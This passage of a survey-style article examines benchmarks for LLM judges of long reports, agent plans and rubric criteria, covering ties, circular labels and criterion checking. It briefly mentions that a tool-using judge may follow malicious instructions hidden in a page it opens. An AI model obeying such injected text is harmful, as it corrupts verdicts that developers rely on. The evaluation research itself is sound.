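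RealDeepResearch is the newly annotated part. The public labels of DeepResearch Bench cover only Chinese reports in plain text, so the researchers collected Chinese and English documents with their tables, figures and layout intact. They wrote 40 tasks in 12 disciplines, with four prompts per task. One prompt sets clear requirements, one weakens them, one leaves out the scoring criteria, and one contains false signs of authority and hidden logical flaws. Four AI systems answered every prompt, which gives 16 documents per task.

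Two annotators with relevant backgrounds scored each document on logical structure, presentation and freedom from bias, and a third settled large disagreements. Their averaged scores were fairly reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The annotators did not check specialist facts exhaustively, so a judge that matches their scores can recognise a well-organised and even-handed document, but that document may still contain factual errors.

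### What rubrics and references add

Eight judges worked in four settings: with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with a reference (such as a correct answer or an expert-written report), and with both. The researchers converted scores and rankings into pairwise preferences, except on VerifyBench, where the verdict is simply right or wrong. These are the average accuracies of the eight judges, in per cent:

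| Data set | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| RealDeepResearch | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| SurGE, structure | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| SurGE, content | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 57.7 | 57.8 | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| MA | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |

The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 67.4%, and only 12 of the 32 combinations exceeded 60%. GPT-5.2 did worse than several open models, so general ability poorly predicts performance here.

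References raised average accuracy from 52.6% to 58.7% on the data sets that have them, but about three quarters of that gain came from VerifyBench. The judge there decides whether an answer matches the reference, so without the reference it has to solve the problem itself. References slightly lowered accuracy on survey content and medical reviews.

*RAVEL* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of references. Its 36 annotators, who had writing backgrounds, rated texts by several models, and a good reference helped the judge most, worth 36% on the end-to-end writing task. The task may explain some of the difference, since a survey or medical review can be good in ways that its reference is not.

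Rubrics helped a lot on DeepResearch Bench but lowered scores by nearly nine points on survey content and four on medical reviews. Adding a rubric to a reference lowered the overall average slightly, from 58.7% to 57.9%. Some prompts with both were too long for the judge, and Chen and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error. They also count refusals as errors, and these occurred mainly on RealDeepResearch tasks about criminal law.

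Length alone does not explain the weak results. The researchers split each data set into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges with plain prompts. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. But on DeepResearch Bench, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group, and some judges did better on longer pieces of creative writing.

### Equal scores and the 50% line

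Chen and colleagues compare the overall results with a random baseline of 50%, which would put most judges on RealDeepResearch below chance. However, a tie counts as correct only if the reference label is also a tie. The reference scores on RealDeepResearch are averages of weighted marks, so two documents will rarely have exactly the same score. A judge that gives two documents an 8 is then almost certain to lose the point. If it scores at random and ties a share t of the pairs, its expected accuracy is:

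accuracy = (1 − t) / 2

With ties on 30% of pairs, that is 35%.

The Kendall's tau values in the appendix confirm that these judges are better than chance. Tau is a rank correlation. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so accuracy would be (1 + tau) / 2. Qwen3-32B, with a plain prompt and its reasoning mode off, has a tau of 0.27 on RealDeepResearch, which would correspond to an accuracy of 64%, but its reported accuracy is 39%. Ties and missing verdicts must account for most of the gap.

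Much of the accuracy gain from rubrics probably came from finer scores with fewer ties, rather than from better judgement of which report is stronger. On RealDeepResearch, rubrics raised average accuracy by six points, but average tau hardly changed (0.226 without a rubric and 0.224 with one). On DeepResearch Bench, accuracy rose by 16 points and tau rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Without ties, that increase in tau would correspond to an accuracy gain of less than three points.

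The 50% baseline is right for WritingPreferenceBench, which leaves out tied labels and averages over both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.1% on this benchmark, and on 78.7% of pairs it chose the same position after the responses were swapped. It is less clear whether the baseline is right for MA, where the label is a tie whenever the eight students' average falls exactly in the middle.

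### How expert the experts are

Experts disagree about long reports too. On DeepResearch Bench, their agreement with one another was 68.4%, so a judge that scores 71% against their average may have little room to improve.

Agreement also depends on how closely an expert's field matches the report's topic. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an LLM judge with closely and loosely matched researchers, and found that the judge's scores correlated better with those of the loosely matched group. On one question, whether the answer was relevant, the closely matched experts agreed with the judge more often (54.7% against 43.3%). The general pattern still suggests that a judge can stand in for an informed reader more easily than for a specialist. Labels from graduate students may therefore overstate how well judges would agree with specialists.

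Asking people to approve a judge's scores is a much easier test than comparing those scores with independent ones. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores and reasons for ten research reports and called 97.5% of them reasonable. MT-Bench voters also often accepted GPT-4's explanation after disagreeing with its verdict.

### When a judge writes the labels

Expert annotation is expensive, so Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, used models to label most of their data. The benchmark's responses average about 3,000 tokens. For question answering, document-based answers, chat and writing, which supply 1,126 items, the labels came from this procedure:

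1. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request.
2. GPT-4o scored the responses on those criteria.
3. The researchers picked one response at random, along with three that had lower scores.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the first response with each of the other three, and the item survived only if the first won every time.

A fifth subset consists of maths problems, where a rule-based check separates right solutions from wrong ones.

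Chen and colleagues object that this is circular. As on RMB, a judge can score higher just by sharing the labelling model's preferences. Huang and colleagues don't discuss this problem and report no human check of the labels. The second model offers some protection against GPT-4o's own quirks but none against biases that both models share, such as a possible preference for length. The winning responses are longer on average in all five subsets. The researchers argue that this isn't necessarily a bias, because a detailed answer often contains more useful information.

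GPT-4o wrote the labels but gained no obvious advantage from doing so. It scored 60.9%, the lowest of the 22 models in the main results, while the top scorer, a small reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 3B, reached 74.9%. GPT-4o's low score doesn't rule out circularity in the labels. It had its own criteria when it labelled the responses but not when it took the test, and its verdicts may depend heavily on them. It may also have been too inconsistent to reproduce its own labels.

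Ties matter a lot on this benchmark too. Most of its items require the judge to identify the best of four responses, and a tie for first place counts as a failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29.2% when it scored each response separately and 69.0% when it chose the best response directly.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues planted false or harmful statements in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They put a similar but harmless statement at the same place in the better response, so that a judge could not identify the worse one just by spotting an insertion. GPT-4o detected fewer errors as the responses got longer, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. An older Skywork reward model remained accurate on longer responses but was better at detecting errors near the end. These labels avoid the circularity problem because the errors were planted.

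### Checking an agent's plan against a script

An agent's work can be judged in parts, as in RuVerBench, which has labels for single criteria on research reports and coding runs. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on an agent's plan, the list of tool calls it intends to make. It contains 3,808 generated business tasks, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a correct plan of two to five calls. The calls form a single chain in some tasks, while in others several independent calls provide input to a later one.

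Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard wording. The harder wordings are vaguer, but the correct plan stays the same. In a validation study, validators unanimously confirmed the increase in difficulty from medium to hard on 93.9% of tasks, but from easy to medium on only 58.1%, so the medium wording is often just a paraphrase of the easy one.

Five models wrote plans. Six judges then marked every plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. The reference labels come from a script, which compares each plan with the correct one, and not from experts. The judge's result is its alignment with the script:

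alignment = average of 1 − |script's mark − judge's mark|

Verma and colleagues say that an independent judge would score 50%, but a much lazier strategy does far better. A judge that gives full marks to everything has an alignment equal to the plans' average mark from the script. The results for the hard wordings, in per cent, are:

| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for everything | Best judge, correct plan hidden | Best judge, correct plan shown |
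|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 79.0 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5 | 73.3 | 77.8 |

On Llama 3.3 70B's plans, no judge without the correct plan did noticeably better than giving every plan full marks. The paper reports that judges without the correct plan converge on 77% to 82% on hard requests, and attributes this ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the task. But the prompt for this setting told judges to give full marks by default, and judges that mostly do so will get similar results whatever their ability. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points on the plans of the two smallest models, and by at most one point on the others.

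#### When the correct answer hurts

Showing the correct plan helped some judges, especially the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, but it lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To find out why, the researchers also showed judges the correct plan for a different task. On the medium wordings of Llama 3.3 70B's plans, Gemini's score fell from 92.1% with no reference to 86.4% with a reference, whether the reference was for the right task or the wrong one.

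The reason for this is less clear. The paper suggests that Gemini penalises harmless departures from the reference order, but its case studies show the opposite error, with Gemini giving undeserved full marks. In one, a user asks whether a cloud bill will exceed the budget, and the plan includes a call that needs a figure no earlier step has produced. Gemini identified the missing figure when it judged the plan without seeing the correct one, but when shown the correct plan, it treated the calls as independent and gave full marks for order.

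#### A strict script and uneven rubric gains

Sometimes the script itself seems wrong. In one task, two independent checks on a payment provide the inputs to a third. A plan that ran the first two in reverse order scored only 0.33 for order, although swapping them doesn't affect the result. The script also gave GPT-5.4's plans lower average marks than those of the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B at every level of difficulty, which suggests that the script penalises sensible alternatives.

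A human annotator reviewed the script's marks for 120 hard requests and accepted 92.7% of them, but only 82.5% of the marks for arguments. After the researchers replaced the rejected marks, QwQ-32B fell from first place to third and GPT-OSS-120B took the lead. This new ranking needs checking because Gemini's alignment fell by 10.2 points, while replacing 35 of 480 marks should change an average by at most 7.3 points.

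Clear instructions affected alignment more than reasoning did. With the correct plan shown, a structured prompt with a separate rubric for each of the four marks raised Qwen3-32B's alignment on Llama 3.3 70B's plans by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. With a different judge and plan writer, the structured prompt raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

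### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge can check an agent's plan by reading it, but often needs more than the record of the run to check the result. If the record shows that the agent updated a spreadsheet, the judge may need to open the spreadsheet to see whether the numbers are right. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of missing evidence: the state of files, databases or web pages that the record doesn't show, and outside facts that the judge lacks. Because a judge can't get either by reading more carefully, *trajectory-judge* (2026) labels every fault planted in an agent's run by whether it appears in the judge's input at all. Without that label, a judge's low score could mean either that it overlooked a fault or that its input didn't show the fault.

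Alternatively, the judge can itself be an agent that searches the web, opens files or runs code before giving its verdict. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such judges on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed each run so that the judge could inspect the final state. Scripts supplied the initial labels for these tasks, and people checked them. For web research, annotators supplied most labels, but six models voted on a small part.

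| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points for both models that had them. The gain for GPT-5 mini was 31 points on presentations but less than two on one type of database task. More rounds of tool use also improved the results, but more reasoning did not consistently help.

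Access to evidence doesn't fully make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro without tools beat GPT-5 mini with them. The absolute scores are also less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 67 if half the runs succeeded. GPT-5 mini without tools may have done worse than that.

This advantage hardly shows on older benchmarks. You et al. compared five judges that carry out extra checks with three reasoning reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. One tool-using judge did best on the first two, but most of the others trailed the reward models, and a reward model scored highest on JudgeBench, at 67.7%. The systems use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The tests also supply a fixed pair of responses, which often contains all the evidence a judge needs. Running code may help on a programming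 item, but the judge has no changed file or database to inspect.

Developers already use such judges to grade agents. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a judge built on GPT-5.5 opens the finished files and investigates suspicious steps in the record, and one of the researchers spot-checked every verdict against the record. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites early work in which a judge of this kind agreed with experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a simple prompted judge. Those figures come from code generation, so they are weak evidence about web research or office work. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, comparing judges that only read the record with judges that can inspect the files on 203 test cases in nine domains.

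Tools also give judges new ways to fail. You et al. warn that a judge may check the wrong claim, misread a search result or follow malicious instructions hidden in a page it opens. Its verdict can then look well supported even though the evidence is bad. A benchmark that records only the final verdict would miss these failures whenever the verdict happened to be right.

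## Benchmarks that check one criterion at a time

When a judge gives a research report 7 out of 10, a developer can't tell which requirements the report failed, or whether the judge checked them at all. Many developers therefore give the judge a list of criteria and add up its verdicts. This works only if someone chooses the right criteria and the judge decides correctly whether the response meets each one. A judge may be good at checking criteria and bad at writing them, so researchers now test the two skills separately.

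### From skill scores to yes-or-no criteria

The first fine-grained methods kept a numerical scale and applied it to narrower questions. FLASK (Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides quality into 12 skills, such as factuality and conciseness, and a judge scores the relevant ones from 1 to 5. Prometheus (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) is an open model trained to follow a custom scoring guide that describes what each score requires. BiGGen Bench (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) has a separate guide like this for every request.

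Scorers using a five-point scale can still disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) compared three judges with the human scores in BiGGen Bench. The two best judges had an average rank correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order.

Newer benchmarks mostly ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response states the boiling point. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) uses this format because people can label such questions reproducibly, while a graded scale needs much more subjective calibration.

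### Checking criteria on long reports and coding runs

RuVerBench has 2,458 instances, each with one criterion, one fixed output and a label for whether the output meets the criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern records of coding agents' runs, which average about 49,400 tokens.

In one simplified example, an agent has a hidden instruction never to reveal secrets from a certain file and never to mention the rule. The user asks for a key from that file. The agent refuses, but gives the rule as its reason. The criterion is whether the agent avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the agent had kept the key secret, which is a different requirement.

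The criteria come from four existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues removed those that call for a personal preference, depend on missing information or combine several independent conditions. For example, they dropped a criterion requiring the "most up-to-date" information unless the task specified a source or date. About 6% of the source criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable. Removing them makes the labels more reliable, but probably makes the test easier than real use, where a judge has to apply such criteria anyway.

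The researchers tested nine professional annotation teams and hired the most accurate one for each kind of output. The hired annotators and an internal group then labelled everything independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.808), and the researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

| Judge or human group | Research reports | Coding runs |
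|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of the two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

These figures are balanced accuracies, averaged over four categories of criteria. Balanced accuracy matters on the coding runs because 83% of the labels are "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would score 83% on plain accuracy.

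The best judges score about as well as the human average, but this doesn't show that they check criteria as well as people do, because the final labels come from the same two groups of people whose scores make up that average. Both groups counted as right when they agreed, and exactly one did when they disagreed, so their average plain error rate had to be half their 9.6% disagreement rate, however able they were. If both groups made the same mistake, a judge that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

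#### Weak categories and kinds of error

On research reports, the median judge scored about 94 on format and 87 on logic. On coding runs, it scored about 81 on the requested task and on planning, but 76 on tool use and on system and project rules. A judge often has to follow the whole run to check the last two categories.

The category scores for coding runs are rough because only 145 criteria in those runs are labeled "not met". If these are spread evenly, the tool category has about 16 of them, and changing the verdict on one changes the category's score by three points.

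Peng and colleagues read the judges' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. Judges sometimes accept partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. Judges also replace a criterion with a norm of their own. In one run, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer to a criterion that required Chinese, because the user had written in English.

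Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely made errors on the same criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on reports and 21% on coding runs. A panel of different models therefore looks promising here, although the researchers tested only repeated votes from one model.

#### Several criteria per call, several votes per criterion

A judge that checks 20 criteria separately has to read the same output 20 times, so developers often put several criteria in one call. This had small, mixed effects on research reports. On coding runs, putting five criteria in each call lowered balanced accuracy by 20 to 35 points for the judges with reported figures, leaving some close to chance. The exact losses are uncertain because these tests used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding criteria, but every tested judge lost accuracy at four or five criteria per call.

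Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped a little. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. It reached about 4.5 points on coding runs and hardly more than one on reports. If a judge gives the right verdict on a criterion with probability p each time, the chance that a majority of three independent votes is right is:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge has a 0.8 chance of assessing a criterion correctly, taking the majority of three independent votes raises that chance to 0.90. If the chance is 0.3, three votes lower it to 0.22, because majority voting favors whichever answer the judge gives more often. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

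The wording of the instructions also affects judges' scores, and a prompt tuned on one judge may not suit another. On coding runs, telling judges to accept only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### Criteria on which judges disagree

RuVerBench's outputs are long, but many of its criteria are straightforward. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, instead looked for difficult criteria on ordinary instruction-following requests. Their 3,486 instances use real responses from nine open models. They took the criteria from existing benchmarks, then used this procedure to select and label them:

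1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each checked a response against its whole list in one call. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four judges agreed.
2. The four judges checked each remaining criterion separately. The 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy subset.
3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 on which these two agreed became the hard subset, and the researchers discarded the others.

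| Judge | Easy | Hard | Part in the labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8 | Set the hard labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9 | None |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6 | Set the hard labels |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 | One of the first four |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 | One of the first four |

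The scores are balanced accuracies. GPT-4o's 56% on the hard subset, which Pan and colleagues emphasise, is a poor guide to how stronger judges perform. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not used in the labelling, scored 27 points higher.

The selection of hard criteria is also part of the reason GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low. The first four judges disagreed on every hard criterion, so at most three of them can have matched the final label, and their average accuracy in that round can't have been above 75%. o3, by contrast, has an advantage because it helped set the labels.

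The top scores may already be near the limit. In a trial on disputed criteria, this labelling method matched human verdicts 85.4% of the time. If the hard labels match human verdicts about as often, a judge that always agreed with people would score roughly 85%, only slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro.

As on RuVerBench, judges did better when they checked criteria separately. With written reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when checking one criterion at a time and 70.4% when checking the whole list at once. The benchmark exaggerates this difference because it includes only criteria that had caused disagreement when judges saw the whole list. The gap was 16 points on the easy subset, where separate checking had also ended the disagreement, and four points on the hard subset.

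Asking for a reason before the verdict raised the scores of both judges tested by 7 to 9 points. The researchers broke down four judges' errors by type, and all four had difficulty with criteria about structure and role-play. A program could check many of the structural criteria instead. It is less clear what would help with a criterion such as whether a reply sounds like "a painfully shy 11 year old girl".

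### How errors on single criteria add up

If a judge is right on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 verdicts on a list right is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 89.4%, GPT-5.4's score on coding runs, the chance is about 11%.

The total score can still be close. Suppose a response meets 12 of 20 equally weighted criteria, so its correct score is 60%. If the judge is 95% accurate on each criterion, mistaken passes and failures partly cancel out. The total is exactly right 46% of the time, and within one criterion, or five points, 88% of the time.

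Random errors of this size do little harm when a developer averages the verdicts over hundreds of responses. But if a response has to meet every criterion to pass, the same judge will reject 64% of perfect responses.

When criteria have unequal weights, some errors change the score much more than others. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. On a list with 4 critical, 6 major and 10 minor criteria, a wrong verdict changes the total score by about ten percentage points if the criterion is critical and about two if it is minor.

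The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. A judge that is generally too lenient makes errors in one direction, and those don't cancel. If every error in the example above were an undeserved pass, and the judge still made one error per list on average, the average total would be 65% instead of 60%.

Judges differ in how many criteria they mark as met. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from a small Qwen model. When the judges saw all the criteria at once and gave no reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges checked each criterion separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

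Tkachenko and colleagues found a similar spread on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. One model's answers scored 73.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 67.5% with GPT-5 mini and 57.1% with Claude Sonnet 5. All three judges, however, scored the model about three points above the same rival. Comparisons made with one judge can therefore be much more reliable than published scores of this kind, which mean little unless the judge is named.

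### Criteria from doctors and other professionals

HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) also provides labels for testing judges. For a set of widely applicable criteria, two to five physicians decided whether a response met them. The benchmark's main judge is GPT-4.1. HealthBench scores judges by macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

Physicians sometimes disagree, so anyone who uses these labels needs a rule for split votes. Paramasivam and Rajkumar tested judges on 29,511 HealthBench verdicts and counted an even split as "not met", so when two physicians disagree, a judge's verdict of "met" is scored as wrong. RubriX, their own small judge, scored 4.8 points below the commercial judge Jev, but they didn't test any of the largest models.

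*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers four other fields: physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its 38 annotators, most with a doctorate or a business degree, wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague. For each task they wrote roughly 15 to 60 criteria, then marked whether responses from o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 met each one. One finance task is to write an investment memo on a fund that pays for vaccines, and one criterion is that the memo mentions how a breach of its liquidity policy could hurt the fund's credit rating.

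Each task took 10 to 20 hours, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41% of the criteria. Two more experts in the same field then relabelled 1,127 of the 7,347 response-criterion pairs. Agreement was excellent, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.912. Professionals can agree on whether a response meets a precise enough criterion, even if they might disagree about its overall quality.

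Judges receive the response and one criterion, without the original task. Their overall score is macro-F1 minus a penalty for favouring some models over others:

bias of the judge towards a model = share of criteria the judge passes − share the experts pass

penalty = largest bias − smallest bias

Suppose a judge's pass rate on the criteria is 4 percentage points higher than the experts' for o3, 1 point lower for Grok 4 and the same for R1. The judge's penalty is then 5 points. A judge that is equally lenient to all three models has no penalty.

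Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 78.2, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.4 while answering with a single word. Longer reasoning generally brought verdicts closer to the experts' but also increased the bias, often in favour of o3. Several judges therefore scored best overall at the low reasoning setting.

Newer judges still fall well short of matching expert labels. Tkachenko and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.58 between GPT-5 mini and ProfBench's labels on more than 3,400 pairs, and none of the larger models they tried did clearly better. On a subset of 367 criteria, people without the relevant training had a kappa of 0.28 with the experts, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5 mini. A developer who uses non-expert annotators to check such a judge could therefore overturn correct verdicts.

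### Choosing the criteria

In all these tests, the judge is given its criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that have to write their own. The researchers selected 1,147 response pairs from existing preference data, favouring complex requests, pairs in which the worse response looks better, and pairs that judges had reasoned about badly. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred one.

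Each judge chose between the responses in a pair under three conditions: with no criteria, with criteria it had written itself, and with the human ones. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
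| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |

Guessing would give 50%. The judges' own criteria helped most of them only slightly, while human criteria added another 22 to 28 points. The size of this gap is specific to these pairs, many of which the researchers kept because judges tend to get them wrong. But the same judges did well on them when given the human criteria, so the difficulty was mostly in knowing what to look for.

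For example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's criteria check the arithmetic, so they reward a response that assumes 3% and calculates a figure, and penalise one that asks for the rate.

On safety requests, most judges scored between 25% and 39%, well below random guessing, when they used their own criteria. When they used human criteria, which state when to refuse, they scored about 90%.

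Across five methods of generating criteria, models recovered 26% to 54% of the criteria on the human list, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched nothing on it. A short list of essentials leaves out many reasonable requirements, so "hallucinations", Zhang and colleagues' term for the unmatched criteria, is too strong. But the extra criteria dilute the score. Generating more criteria didn't help, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human list.

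Later work has not closed the gap. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model draft five lists of criteria and keep the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. The model then adds criteria for missing requirements and removes misleading ones. With GPT-5.1 writing the lists, scores based on them favored the right response in 59.8% of RubricBench comparisons, against 59.3% for the next best method. The 59.8% figure covers only the half of the comparisons in which the two responses' scores differed clearly.

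Their results are better when they compare rankings of eight models' responses instead of hard pairs. Across four benchmarks, the rankings from their lists had an average correlation of 0.43 with those from expert lists. They recommend that experts review generated criteria before use, which seems wise given that level of agreement.

### What a list leaves out

Even an expert's list of criteria can miss much of what makes work good. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to grade answers to 30 legal tasks, either by using an expert-written list of criteria or by choosing between two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and nuance.

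The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of direct comparisons. When they scored answers using the lists, that answer came out ahead in only 54.2%, counting ties as half. Scoring an answer with the lists took a median of 4.7 minutes, while a direct comparison took 1.9. Two answers from different levels earned the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. In PRIMEAPE, people also judged answers to be tied much more often on most single criteria than on overall quality.

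When the researchers pooled the verdicts on each task, the rankings from direct comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for the lists. Pooling explains most of the improvement over the 66.9% accuracy of single verdicts. Each pair of levels received about 17 votes per task, and if votes are independent and each is right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. Pooling more scores from a list can't help in this way if the list gives no credit for the quality in question.

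The lists' poor result may partly reflect answer length, because the better answers were longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test this, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the lower-quality answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and lawyers judged 300 of the pairs again. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, the share at equal length is the midpoint, 57%. That is slightly above the 54.2% from the lists, although the two figures cover different pairs. The extra text may contain useful analysis, so the experiment can't show how much of the original preference was a mistake.

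LLM judges had similar trouble with the lists. All eight judges tested picked the higher-level answer more often when comparing answers directly than when scoring with the lists. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more points for what they contained but also deducted more for faults, and the two effects offset each other. Ignoring the deductions substantially improved its ranking but made little difference to the lawyers' scores. A developer who uses negative criteria should therefore check them separately.

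Paramasivam and Rajkumar tested three other judges on the lawyers' verdicts for each criterion and found that none could reliably rank answers to the same task, with average correlations of at most 0.07. Noise in the labels probably explains part of this, since lawyers who scored the same answer agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.44.

A list of criteria also needs a rule for combining them. In one RubricBench case, both responses met every human criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a criterion of its own. In another, the judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the user needed, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Weights help with trade-offs, but someone has to set them, and adding up points can't express a rule that one failure outweighs everything else.

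Tkachenko and colleagues found that the example answers physicians wrote for HealthBench don't score highly on its criteria, which physicians also wrote. The answers may have real gaps, or the criteria may demand more than a good doctor would write. A benchmark that only tests whether a judge applied each criterion correctly can't distinguish between these explanations. LongJudgeBench can at least compare the result with an overall human judgement, and on that benchmark rubrics helped on some kinds of work and hurt on others.

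## Wrong labels and surface clues in the benchmarks

A judge's score means little if the reference labels are faulty. When a label is wrong, a judge loses a point for a good verdict, which mostly lowers the scores of good judges. When a correct label is easy to predict from something like length, a judge can gain the point without assessing quality, and this mostly helps bad judges. A benchmark can have either fault without the other.

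### How models' answers expose a wrong label

Rechecking 20,000 labels by hand is impractical. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to work out which labels to suspect. (Land also helped to build RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks they audited.)

Item response theory comes from educational and psychological testing. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question at the same time, using only the record of who got what right. Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Item Response Theory for NLP*, include finding annotation errors among its uses for language data. In the version that Land and Bikel use, a model of ability θ agrees with the benchmark's label with probability:

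P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model agrees with the label with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d. On an ordinary pair, weak models guess and strong ones get it right, so c is about 0.5 and d is close to 1. If the label is wrong, stronger models reject it more often, so the curve slopes the other way and d is close to 0.

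With a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the chance of agreeing with the label is:

| Model's ability | Label right (d = 1) | Label wrong (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
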